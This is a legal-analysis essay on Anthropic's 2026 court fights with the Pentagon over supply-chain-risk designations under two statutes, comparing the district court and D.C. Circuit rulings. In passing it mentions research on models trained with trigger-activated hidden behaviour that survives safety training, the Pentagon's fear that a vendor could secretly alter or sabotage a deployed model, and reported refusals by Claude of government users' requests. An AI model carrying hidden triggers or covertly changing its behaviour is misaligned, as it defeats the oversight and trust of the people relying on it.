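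A court would normally decide the case, since interpreting contracts is ordinary legal work, but secrecy could end the suit. In 1876 the Supreme Court threw out a suit for the unpaid wages of a Civil War spy whom President Lincoln had hired at $200 a month, because a trial would expose a contract that both sides had meant to keep secret. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the builders of a stealth aircraft that the Navy had cancelled said the Navy had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. The state secrets privilege kept the courts from hearing that defence, so the justices left both sides where they had stood on the day the suit began. A vendor with an unproven claim about a classified strike would likewise get no remedy.

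If the case survived, the vendor would be in a stronger position than most people who challenge the executive on security. The government is a party to the contract, and the judge interprets the wording without deferring to the contracting officer. The Pentagon could not win merely by calling the surveillance "targeted", but it might still win on the facts because it would hold the logs.

Contract remedies would not enforce either rule. No judge would order the Pentagon to stop the surveillance or to put an officer back in charge of the strikes. The vendor could recover any losses, and the Pentagon could end the contract immediately.

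### What a vendor can still get

Companies also bargain over these terms for reasons other than being able to sue. Many officers will respect a supplier's limit without a judge's order, as they do other rules. Negotiation also makes officials put what they want in writing. Three months of emails between Amodei and Michael went into the record that a judge later examined, and Congress learned from the public refusal which two limits the Pentagon would not accept. OpenAI got its clause on purchased data within three days of publishing a weaker one.

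A vendor can also end its work with the government. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors. A vendor today may have somewhat more leverage than Google had, because Hegseth's memorandum requires the military to get new models within 30 days of their public release. If a company stopped supplying them, the Pentagon would be left with an ageing model, which Hegseth had called unacceptable.

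That leverage depends on rivals refusing the same work, and Hegseth was right that he had others to choose from. The June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11 also directs agencies to drop vendors that repeatedly act against its policy. Anthropic's refusal put far more than its $200 million agreement at risk, because Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, made every company that sold to the military choose between the Pentagon and Claude, even for work unrelated to defence.

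## March to August 2026: a district court rejects the Pentagon's reasons

On March 9, 2026, Anthropic sued in the federal district court in San Francisco to challenge three actions, including Hegseth's ban on military contractors dealing with the company. Government lawyers later conceded to Judge Rita Lin that Hegseth had no legal power to impose the ban.

Trump had acted first, in the post that told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and said the government would not do business with the company again. Lin pointed out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that this covered agencies with no part in defence, such as the National Endowment for the Arts, which could not have used Claude to design its website. Hegseth's ban went further into private business, because a company whose customer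 service chatbot ran on Claude could not have worked for the military. Neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's cited a statute.

The third action was a letter dated March 3 designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the Pentagon's own power to exclude suppliers from its most sensitive systems. A second letter made a similar finding under section 4713, and only the D.C. Circuit can review that finding.

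### What section 3252 requires

Congress wrote section 3252 in 2010, worried that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The section defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on the system or degrade it. The Secretary may then exclude the supplier from those systems, but not from other agencies' work or from contractors' unrelated business.

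The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out what has to happen before a designation:

1. The Secretary consults procurement officials and other relevant officials.
2. The Under Secretary for Intelligence assesses the risk, a step that the Pentagon's own regulations add.
3. The Secretary determines in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.
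4. The Secretary notifies committees of Congress and explains which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not work.

The government normally gives a contractor notice and a chance to respond before barring it from contracts. Section 3252 does not require this. Lin thought this was presumably because most hostile suppliers would be foreign and have no due process rights. The Pentagon had never before applied the label to an American company.

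### The injunction of March 26

Lin ruled on March 26 that Anthropic would probably win, and she barred the agencies from enforcing any of the three actions while the case continued. She wrote that nothing in section 3252 supported the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could become a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) required Anthropic to post a $100 bond, and she delayed the order's effect for seven days. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 (Axios, *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling*, 2026) but never asked for an emergency stay.

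Lawyers disagreed about how much the order helped Anthropic. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense (2026) that some thought it did not affect the section 4713 designation, which would leave Anthropic in much the same practical position as before. In April Lin refused to pause her case during the appeal and the D.C. Circuit suit, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al*. The government then had to file the papers behind its decision.

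### Four pages of reasons

Those papers contained one explanation of why Anthropic was a risk, a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who was negotiating with the company. He wrote it on Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation.

Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He said the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He argued that the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic had insisted on limits stricter than the law, wanted a role in approving operations, and dealt with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and because one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation.

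The Pentagon's main fear was unfounded. Anthropic submitted evidence that once a Claude model is running on Pentagon systems, the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type into it. The evidence also showed that the model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government did not dispute any of this.

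The government's lawyers changed their argument. In a sworn declaration on March 17, Michael had said that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in model updates, and by summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a new version with something harmful hidden inside. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's opaque model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

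### Deference, and what officials did

Lin accepted that the government is "certainly owed deference on weighty issues of national security". She looked at whether officials had behaved as though they feared sabotage, and did not try to estimate how likely it was.

The Pentagon had used Claude for two years with both limits in place, had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work and had recorded no supply-chain concern. On February 24 Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael sent Anthropic new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defence, and news outlets reported that the National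 Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

The government answered that the talks helped its case, because officials trying to punish a critic would not have kept negotiating. That is reasonable, and a buyer can want a product while distrusting its maker. But government lawyers also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the contract. If Michael believed that, a signed contract would not have made Claude safe, and it is hard to see why he was still trying to get one.

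A judge can make this kind of comparison without knowing much about AI or war, but it depends on officials leaving evidence of what they were thinking. These officials left a great deal, and the government filed the whole record on the court's public docket.

### Punishment for speaking

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech, not just that it could have.

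Government lawyers argued that the case was a contract dispute and did not involve speech. Lin replied that contract talks can raise matters of great public concern, as the Supreme Court held in a 2018 case about public employees' unions, and that Anthropic was debating how far the government should use advanced AI. The government did not dispute that the measures would deter speech. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood.

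The evidence of motive was nearly as plain as in the law firms' cases. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's conduct in the press as a reason for the higher risk. The government claimed it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused its terms without commenting publicly. But Lin found nothing in the record from before the dispute became public to suggest that anyone at the Pentagon distrusted the company.

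The government also wanted her to apply a more lenient rule from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). An Illinois school board had dismissed a teacher, Marvin Pickering, for criticising its spending in a letter to a newspaper. He won, but the Supreme Court accepted that a government employer may restrict its employees' speech if its interest in running an efficient service outweighs their interest in speaking. In 1996 the Court extended this balancing test to independent contractors, in the case of a Kansas rubbish haulier who had criticised county officials.

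The extension makes sense when a government ends a contract or declines to award one, since any customer may do that. Lin held that the government had acted against Anthropic as a sovereign, because it permanently shut the company out of every federal agency, told private firms to shun it, and made public announcements that seemed meant to warn other companies. *Pickering* covers only the government's power as an employer or customer. Government counsel had conceded at the hearing that the test would not apply to actions outside a contractual relationship.

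Lin also applied *Pickering* in case an appeals court disagreed, and Anthropic still won. A fear that someone might poison a military model could not justify banning Claude at agencies with no role in national security.

Counsel's answers on this point may have hurt the government. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account of the July 30 hearing, Parloff (2026) reports that Lin asked about a government ending the defence contracts of everyone who had ever criticised the President, on the ground that it could no longer trust them. James Harlow of the Justice Department said the legality would depend on what facts the government could present.

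### No warning and no hearing

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a protected interest. Damage to reputation counts only if the plaintiff also loses a legal right, a rule lawyers call "stigma-plus". The classic example is a Wisconsin law that let officials post the names of people who drank too much and made it illegal to sell them alcohol. The Supreme Court held in 1971 that those people were entitled to a hearing before their names were posted.

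Lin found a close parallel in a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, had objected to the Pentagon's public list of "Chinese military companies", and the appeals court held that the government should have told Hesai about its evidence beforehand. Anthropic had lost its right to compete for federal work, and the government had called it a danger to national security. The government pointed to news of Anthropic's growing revenue, but that growth came after the March injunction suspended the measures.

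With notice, Anthropic could also have explained in a letter that it had no access to deployed models, and the Pentagon might have dropped the memorandum's mistaken central claim before relying on it. The government can skip notice in an emergency, such as when a terrorist group might move its money, but it did not show one here, and Hegseth had given his own department six months to stop using Claude.

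### Beyond the statute

Anthropic's claims under the APA concerned Hegseth and the Pentagon. Lin quickly rejected the ban on contractors because the government admitted that no law authorised it. The government's lawyers argued that the post therefore could not have meant what it said and was not a final decision that anyone could challenge. Lin read the post literally and treated it as final, because Hegseth had called the decision final and never withdrawn it, law firms had warned clients about it, and the Pentagon could have enforced it quietly by not renewing contracts. If courts could not review orders that officials had no power to issue, the most clearly illegal orders would be the hardest to challenge.

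In reviewing the formal designation, Lin first interpreted Section 3252 as covering covert acts such as hacking or planting malicious code. Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. Its lawyer, Michael Mongan, had told her at the hearing that a real saboteur would have promised anything and then done the damage. The government asked for the most deferential review, arguing that it had special expertise in predicting supply-chain risk. Lin answered that even "maximum deference" could not justify the designation without some articulable reason to suspect covert sabotage. If distrust of a stubborn supplier were enough, Congress's limits on the power would have no effect.

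The government effectively conceded that it had not followed the required procedure, but argued that the errors were harmless. Hegseth had stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of any. He had sent Congress six identical notices without the explanation the statute requires. The risk assessment should have come from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was bargaining with Anthropic at the time. Michael said that a reorganisation had given his office the job, but the Pentagon had not changed its regulation. Lin refused to assume that following the procedure would have made no difference.

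Lin also found the designation arbitrary and capricious, relying on *State Farm* and the census case. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed an agency to reach a result that its leaders already favoured. But that agency had spent six weeks reconsidering, while Hegseth announced the result on a Friday and signed the formal determination the next Tuesday. This timing, the shifting explanations and the missing steps persuaded her that the stated reason was a pretext.

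Lin admitted Michael's friendly email of March 4 as further evidence for that conclusion, though she did not need it. The email was not in the agency's record, but she allowed it because there were already signs of bad faith.

### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic had also argued that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers because no statute and no part of the Constitution authorised it. Lin rejected that claim because the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a President does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding a statute, and because Anthropic had mentioned the procurement statutes only in passing. Lin condemned the directive as retaliation imposed without due process, but did not hold that a President lacks the power to tell agencies to stop using a product.

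The APA separately forbids agencies from imposing sanctions that the law does not authorise. Anthropic won this claim against nine agencies, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department, which had described their orders as "internal IT housekeeping". It lost against five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because it had not proved that they made a final decision. It lost every claim against a few bodies that had done nothing, such as the Federal Reserve Board.

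### The case for the Pentagon

Harlow's argument at the July hearing was better than the memorandum he had to defend. He argued that a military has to trust an AI vendor more than it has to trust a gunmaker. An army can take a rifle apart and check that it meets specifications, but it cannot do that with an AI model, which government lawyers called "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The Pentagon also constantly needs new versions, any of which might contain a guardrail that the vendor has not disclosed. He thought the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed how this might happen, with far worse results in combat.

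The worry about hidden behaviour has some basis. In 2024 Anthropic's own researchers trained models with hidden behaviour that appeared only after a trigger, and standard safety training did not reliably remove it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon's tests could catch such problems, partly because the government offered no evidence that they would miss them. But the same worry applies to every AI company, including the ones the Pentagon hired instead.

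Harlow agreed that officials need specific facts before they can say they have lost trust, and the facts about Anthropic were thin. The executive who questioned the operation had spoken to another vendor and taken no action, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The government also cited an internal note in which Amodei accused it of lying, but the press published that note on March 4, after Hegseth had made the designation.

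The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, criticised the ruling the next day. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that the words "national security" cannot end judicial review, but thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that commanders face when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". He argued that a company should not become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto" over them. The institute had argued in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that a vendor can create this kind of danger without intending sabotage.

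The objection to Anthropic's veto is a good reason to stop buying Claude, and nobody in the case disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. But it does not justify the designation, because section 3252 covers sabotage by adversaries, and Congress would have to widen it to cover suppliers who are merely inconvenient. Anthropic also had less control than "veto" suggests, because it could neither see nor stop what the Pentagon did with the model.

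The government also argued that ending Anthropic's own contracts would not have removed Claude from the Pentagon, because Claude was used there largely inside other companies' products. Lin noted that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict the use of barred subcontractors.

### How a more careful Pentagon might have done

Suppose Hegseth had posted nothing and waited two months, and the Under Secretary for Intelligence had written a long classified assessment of how hard it is to find hidden behaviour in a model. Suppose the Pentagon had also sent Anthropic an unclassified summary, considered its reply, told Congress why closer testing would not be enough, and left the press out of the final document.

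Much of Lin's ruling would not apply to that case. The Ninth Circuit had recently upheld an executive order against federal employees' unions despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points, because the order itself had a legitimate security reason. Lin distinguished the union case because the insults appeared in the actions against Anthropic themselves. A careful Pentagon would still have to overcome her reading of the statute, under which a supplier's open disagreement is not a sign of sabotage, and that reading would probably be the most useful part of the ruling to the next vendor.

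### The remedy and the Ninth Circuit

The government asked Lin to send the designation back without cancelling it, so that the Pentagon could fix any defects while Anthropic stayed excluded. Harlow predicted that the Pentagon would reach the same decision. The D.C. Circuit had done something similar in Hesai's case, but it had found only procedural errors there. Lin cancelled the designation and refused a seven-day delay, because the government had obeyed the March injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

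According to *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026), Lin's separate order on relief also cancelled the ban on contractors and the nine agencies' orders, and permanently barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's directive. The order's fourteenth paragraph leaves the Pentagon free to decline Anthropic's products or move to another provider by lawful means. Harlow had told Lin that the Pentagon expected to finish removing Claude by September 30.

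The judgment therefore enforces neither of the limits that started the dispute. The Pentagon can buy another company's model and use it for any lawful purpose, and the ruling gives no rights to people whom the Pentagon uses such a model to watch or target. Lin had written in March that it was not for her court to say who should decide on safe uses of AI. She protected a vendor's ability to refuse, and to explain the refusal publicly, while losing only one customer. That matters to contract limits because few companies would hold out if refusing also meant losing every client that sells to the military.

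After the ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. He had a legal basis for this, since the section 4713 designation was not before Lin.

The government's appeal against the March injunction has been on hold in the Ninth Circuit since April 27. Both sides had asked the court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision, which the judges thought might narrow the issues, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026). The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)), but that case was still open in November because Anthropic had requested reconsideration. Lee and colleagues think Lin's final judgment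 has probably superseded the Ninth Circuit appeal anyway.

The government had 60 days, until October 26, to file a new appeal challenging the judgment itself. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios expected it to appeal, but the press does not appear to have reported a new filing by early December. Even if Lin's judgment stands, other judges do not have to follow a district court's reasoning.

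## April to December 2026: an appeals court accepts the Pentagon's reasons under another statute

While Judge Lin examined the Pentagon's use of section 3252, three appeals judges in Washington reviewed its other designation of Anthropic. Hegseth made both designations on March 3, largely for the reasons in Michael's memorandum. The second relied on section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Notice & Comment describes as rarely used. Section 4713 lets an agency head exclude a supplier of risky information technology from the agency's contracts and from other companies' work for the agency. A supplier has 60 days to challenge an exclusion.

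### One company's money and a war

On March 11 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay, which would have suspended the exclusion until the judges ruled. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on April 8 in an unsigned order. A court considering a stay asks how likely the applicant is to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm, and how a stay would affect the other side and the public. The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and declined to predict the answers, so they decided on harm alone.

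The judges thought Anthropic mainly stood to lose money. In their view, a hearing before the exclusion would have mattered to the company only as a way to keep its contracts, and Anthropic had not shown that the dispute had stopped it from speaking. Amodei had said publicly that the exclusion would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, and he had told his staff that the public saw them as heroes. The judges accepted that the losses might be large and that Anthropic would have no way to recover them.

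The judges weighed this against the risk of making the military keep "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" in the middle of a war. They mentioned Claude's built-in safeguards, a recent disagreement over which military uses the existing policy allowed, and Amodei's description of some of the department's statements as lies. They described the choice as one between "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and judges managing how the Pentagon buys AI during a conflict.

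That framing helped the government. A stay would probably not have required Hegseth to sign anything new with Anthropic, but it would have let other contractors keep using Claude in their Pentagon work, and the judges had good reason to be wary of ordering that in wartime.

Two weeks earlier Lin had blocked the government-wide ban, so Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could still work for other agencies, according to MeriTalk. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, called the refusal a "resounding victory for military readiness", although the judges had not ruled on whether the exclusion was lawful. They expedited the case and told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them.

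At the May 19 hearing, Katsas said that even without the insults and the fear of a real-time kill switch, the Pentagon would still be concerned because "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Sharon Swingle, for the government, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Lin later treated the government's move away from the kill switch as a sign of pretext, whereas Katsas seemed to ask only whether the remaining concern was good enough.

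### "An adversary" and "any person"

On September 25 the court ruled for the Pentagon, 2–1, with Katsas writing for himself and Rao. The two statutes define supply-chain risk in similar sentences, but the differences matter a great deal:

| Part of the definition | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
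| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade a system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate a product's function, use or operation |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
| Who reviews a designation | A district court, then an appeals court | The D.C. Circuit only |

A Lawfare contributor traces section 3252 to a foreign intelligence service's use of malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks, and reads the section's verbs as describing covert, hostile acts. An American company that openly refuses a contract term is hard to call an adversary, and "subvert" suggests working against something from within. Unlike section 3252, section 4713 does not use the words "adversary" or "subvert."

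The majority accepted that this difference mattered. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition, but that they did not control a case under the wider one. The courts therefore did not contradict each other on the meaning of the two statutes.

### Why Anthropic's motives did not matter

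Anthropic argued that Congress had passed the 2018 act to stop hostile states and other bad actors, so a supplier could count as a risk only if it meant harm. The majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case. Katsas had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

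The text gives this reading some support. Congress attached the word "maliciously" only to introducing unwanted functions, which suggests it did not mean to require malice for the other acts in the list. The reading also makes practical sense, because software that refuses a soldier's order causes the same trouble whether its maker intended sabotage or had moral objections.

But these dictionary meanings cover a great deal of ordinary business. Bitmanagement's licence for the Navy, for example, relied on a tool to cap the number of users. Such a tool controls a product's operation to decline some uses of it, which appears to meet the majority's definition. The definition therefore covers nearly all software companies. The Secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security, so a seat limit is unlikely to lead to a blacklisting.

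### A model that changes with each version

Anthropic said it had no back door into models running on Pentagon systems and no switch to turn them off. The majority replied that the company needed neither, because it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas noted in his opinion that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

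He also relied on an argument about a real operation, the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Media reports that Anthropic put into the record said it had raised concerns about Claude's role in the capture with Palantir, a defence contractor that used Claude. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Michael had written that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. In the majority's view, the episode left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

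The point about updates is sound, since a military that needs the newest model must accept whatever training the vendor has given it. Its link to the actual dispute is weaker. Anthropic's two bans were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. The refusals that had annoyed government users were about other things, at least in the episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The majority inferred from those refusals that a future Claude might decline lawful military work. That is possible, but if a model openly refuses a task during the Pentagon's own testing, a later refusal is unlikely to surprise a commander.

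### A clean break

Section 4713, like section 3252, requires the Secretary to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". For example, the Pentagon might have barred Claude from weapons systems but kept it in office software. The majority held that Hegseth did not have to work through such options. He could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every possible use of Claude by each of the department's main contractors.

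There is a good argument for this. Checking hundreds of contractors' products one at a time during a war would take many people and many months, and the word "reasonably" leaves room to consider that burden. But *State Farm* bars judges from supplying a reason the agency never gave, and the record, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called "slim", didn't contain this one. Unless Hegseth gave it later, when he refused to reconsider, the majority came close to supplying it for him.

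### A hearing after the decision

The 2018 act normally requires an agency to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before it decides. The agency's head can postpone both if "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, but has to provide them as soon as practicable afterwards. Hegseth relied on this exception. Events then ran as follows:

1. On March 3 Hegseth signed the determination.
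2. On March 4 Anthropic received notice by email.
3. On March 6 the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.
4. On March 19 the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents, and the company responded.
5. On June 3 Hegseth refused to change his mind.

Anthropic said there had been no emergency. The majority held that even if Hegseth should have given notice first, the mistake was harmless, because Anthropic had since "mounted a failed challenge" and could not show that an earlier challenge would have gone better. The majority also rejected the constitutional due process claim, reasoning that the need to move quickly allowed a hearing after the exclusion instead of before it.

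Judges often overlook procedural errors that changed nothing, and sending the case back might only have produced the same decision again. But officials are less likely to be persuaded after they have publicly announced a decision than before they have made it. If this version of the rule always lets a failed hearing after the decision make up for the lack of one before it, an agency has little reason to hold the earlier hearing. The 180 days allowed for removal also count against the claim of urgency, as they had in Lin's court.

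### A refused contract or a punished opinion

On the First Amendment, the majority agreed with Anthropic that its advocacy on AI safety was protected speech and that the exclusion was serious enough to support a retaliation claim, but it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Katsas relied on the order of events, in an argument that Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and through 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon gave it more work. In January 2026 Amodei published a long article calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted only after he refused the "any lawful use" term on February 26.

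Katsas gave little weight to the angry post Hegseth made the next day, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether executive action is lawful. He thought that, apart from its insults, the post was about a supplier that would not give the Pentagon full access.

The chronology is good evidence that the Pentagon did not mind Anthropic's general opinions. It is much weaker evidence about the public refusal, because Amodei rejected the contract term and told the press why in the same statement. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same events, partly because Michael's memorandum cited the company's conduct in the press. The majority did not treat that citation as evidence that speech had caused the exclusion.

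The two courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which went far beyond a contract dispute with the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude out of its own supply chain, which is much closer to what a dissatisfied customer would do.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the definition should have decided the case. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, and she interpreted it by the other items, as lawyers often do with lists. If a lease says that a tenant may not smash, burn or otherwise alter the furniture, polishing a table literally alters it, but few landlords would call that a breach. On her reading, section 4713 covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and Anthropic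 had been open about its restrictions from the start.

She therefore concluded that Anthropic did not meet the definition and that the Pentagon had no power under the act to exclude the company. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse mistakenly reports in its summary of the case that she thought Anthropic met the definition.) She did not decide the First Amendment question.

Henderson also argued that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Under the majority's definition, she wrote, a contractor that can enforce contract limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Her criticism is hard to answer because the statute refers to a risk that someone may do something, which fits a hidden danger better than a contract term both sides have read.

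### What Congress was worried about

Henderson drew on the act's legislative history, meaning the hearings, committee reports and speeches that came before it. Frazier (2026) makes a similar case in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, published in Lawfare. He argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words describe different threats from the one the Pentagon claimed to face. He accepts that legislative history cannot settle a case, but thinks it can help judges choose between possible meanings. The act's timing fits his view, since Congress passed it in December 2018, soon after barring agencies from using antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky and equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

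The majority's defenders can reply that laws often reach further than the problem that prompted them. In 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously held that a ban on sex discrimination at work covers men who harass other men, although Congress was not thinking of that when it passed the ban in 1964. Congress could have limited the 2018 act to foreign adversaries, as it had limited section 3252 to adversaries, but it wrote "any person." This reply is a fair answer on who can create a risk, but it explains much less about what "manipulate" means, since Henderson's reading would also cover an American saboteur.

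### Interpretation and deference

Both sides of the panel decided for themselves what the statute meant, as *Loper Bright* requires, using the ordinary tools for reading a text. Deference came in afterwards. CCIA notes that the majority called for "more deference" on questions involving "assessments of national security". The disagreements with California sort roughly like this:

| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit majority | Source of the difference |
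|---|---|---|---|
| Must a supplier act covertly or with hostility? | Yes | No | Different statutes |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once the Pentagon is running it | Yes, by training new versions | Emphasis on different facts |
| Did officials properly rule out milder steps? | No, the record discussed none | Yes, a clean break was reasonable | Mostly deference |
| Did the procedural errors matter? | Yes | No | Different views of harmless error |
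| Was speech a cause? | Yes | No | Different readings of much the same events |

The wording of section 4713 made the government's victory possible but not inevitable, since Henderson applied the same words and ruled for Anthropic. If Lin had applied section 4713 as Katsas read it, she would have lost her strongest argument about the statute, but her findings of pretext and retaliation would have remained.

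The majority's interpretation also made its deference matter more. Under Lin's reading of section 3252, officials need some specific reason to suspect sabotage, which a judge can look for in the record. Under the majority's reading of section 4713, a supplier that restricts its product already meets the definition, so the remaining questions are whether excluding it is necessary and whether milder steps would be enough. Both depend on predictions about security, on which judges defer most. A court can therefore interpret a statute independently and still adopt a reading that leaves it little to review.

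Katsas had a principled reason to stop there. The Clearinghouse quotes him as saying that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", and that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may keep a veto from inside military systems. Judges know little about how a war is going, and if Hegseth was wrong about Claude, it is the military that will lose capability. But the officials who made this judgement had just failed to reach agreement with the supplier they were judging, so their opinion of it deserved less trust, and the majority did not adjust for this.

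### The request to the full court

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. It also argues that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent and with Lin's judgment. Appeals courts seldom rehear a case because a district judge elsewhere disagreed, so the claimed conflict with the circuit's own decisions probably matters more. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company warned that American firms could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

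On November 20, when the court had still not decided whether to rehear the case, Morse predicted that it probably would. It appears not to have decided by early December either. If the judges agree to rehear it, they will normally cancel the panel's judgment in the meantime, as the Fifth Circuit did with the Alien Enemies Act ruling. That would not restore Claude to the Pentagon, because Hegseth's exclusion would stay in force unless the judges suspended it too.

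### What a vendor with a usage policy now faces

A company seeking a Pentagon contract can still ask for limits on how the military uses its model, and the Pentagon can still agree to them. But if the Pentagon changes its mind, as it did with Anthropic after two years, it can now both end the contract and bar the company from other contractors' work for the department. It can do this without showing that the company meant any harm and, if it claims urgency, without first giving a hearing. It must sign a written determination and notify the company, and a court will then read its reasons sympathetically.

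The judges noted in April that the Pentagon's exclusion does not stop a defence contractor from using Claude for its other customers. But Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome suggest contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A company with one Pentagon contract and fifty private customers might well find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that nobody used it on the Pentagon contract. Such caution could bring back part of the boycott that Lin had struck down.

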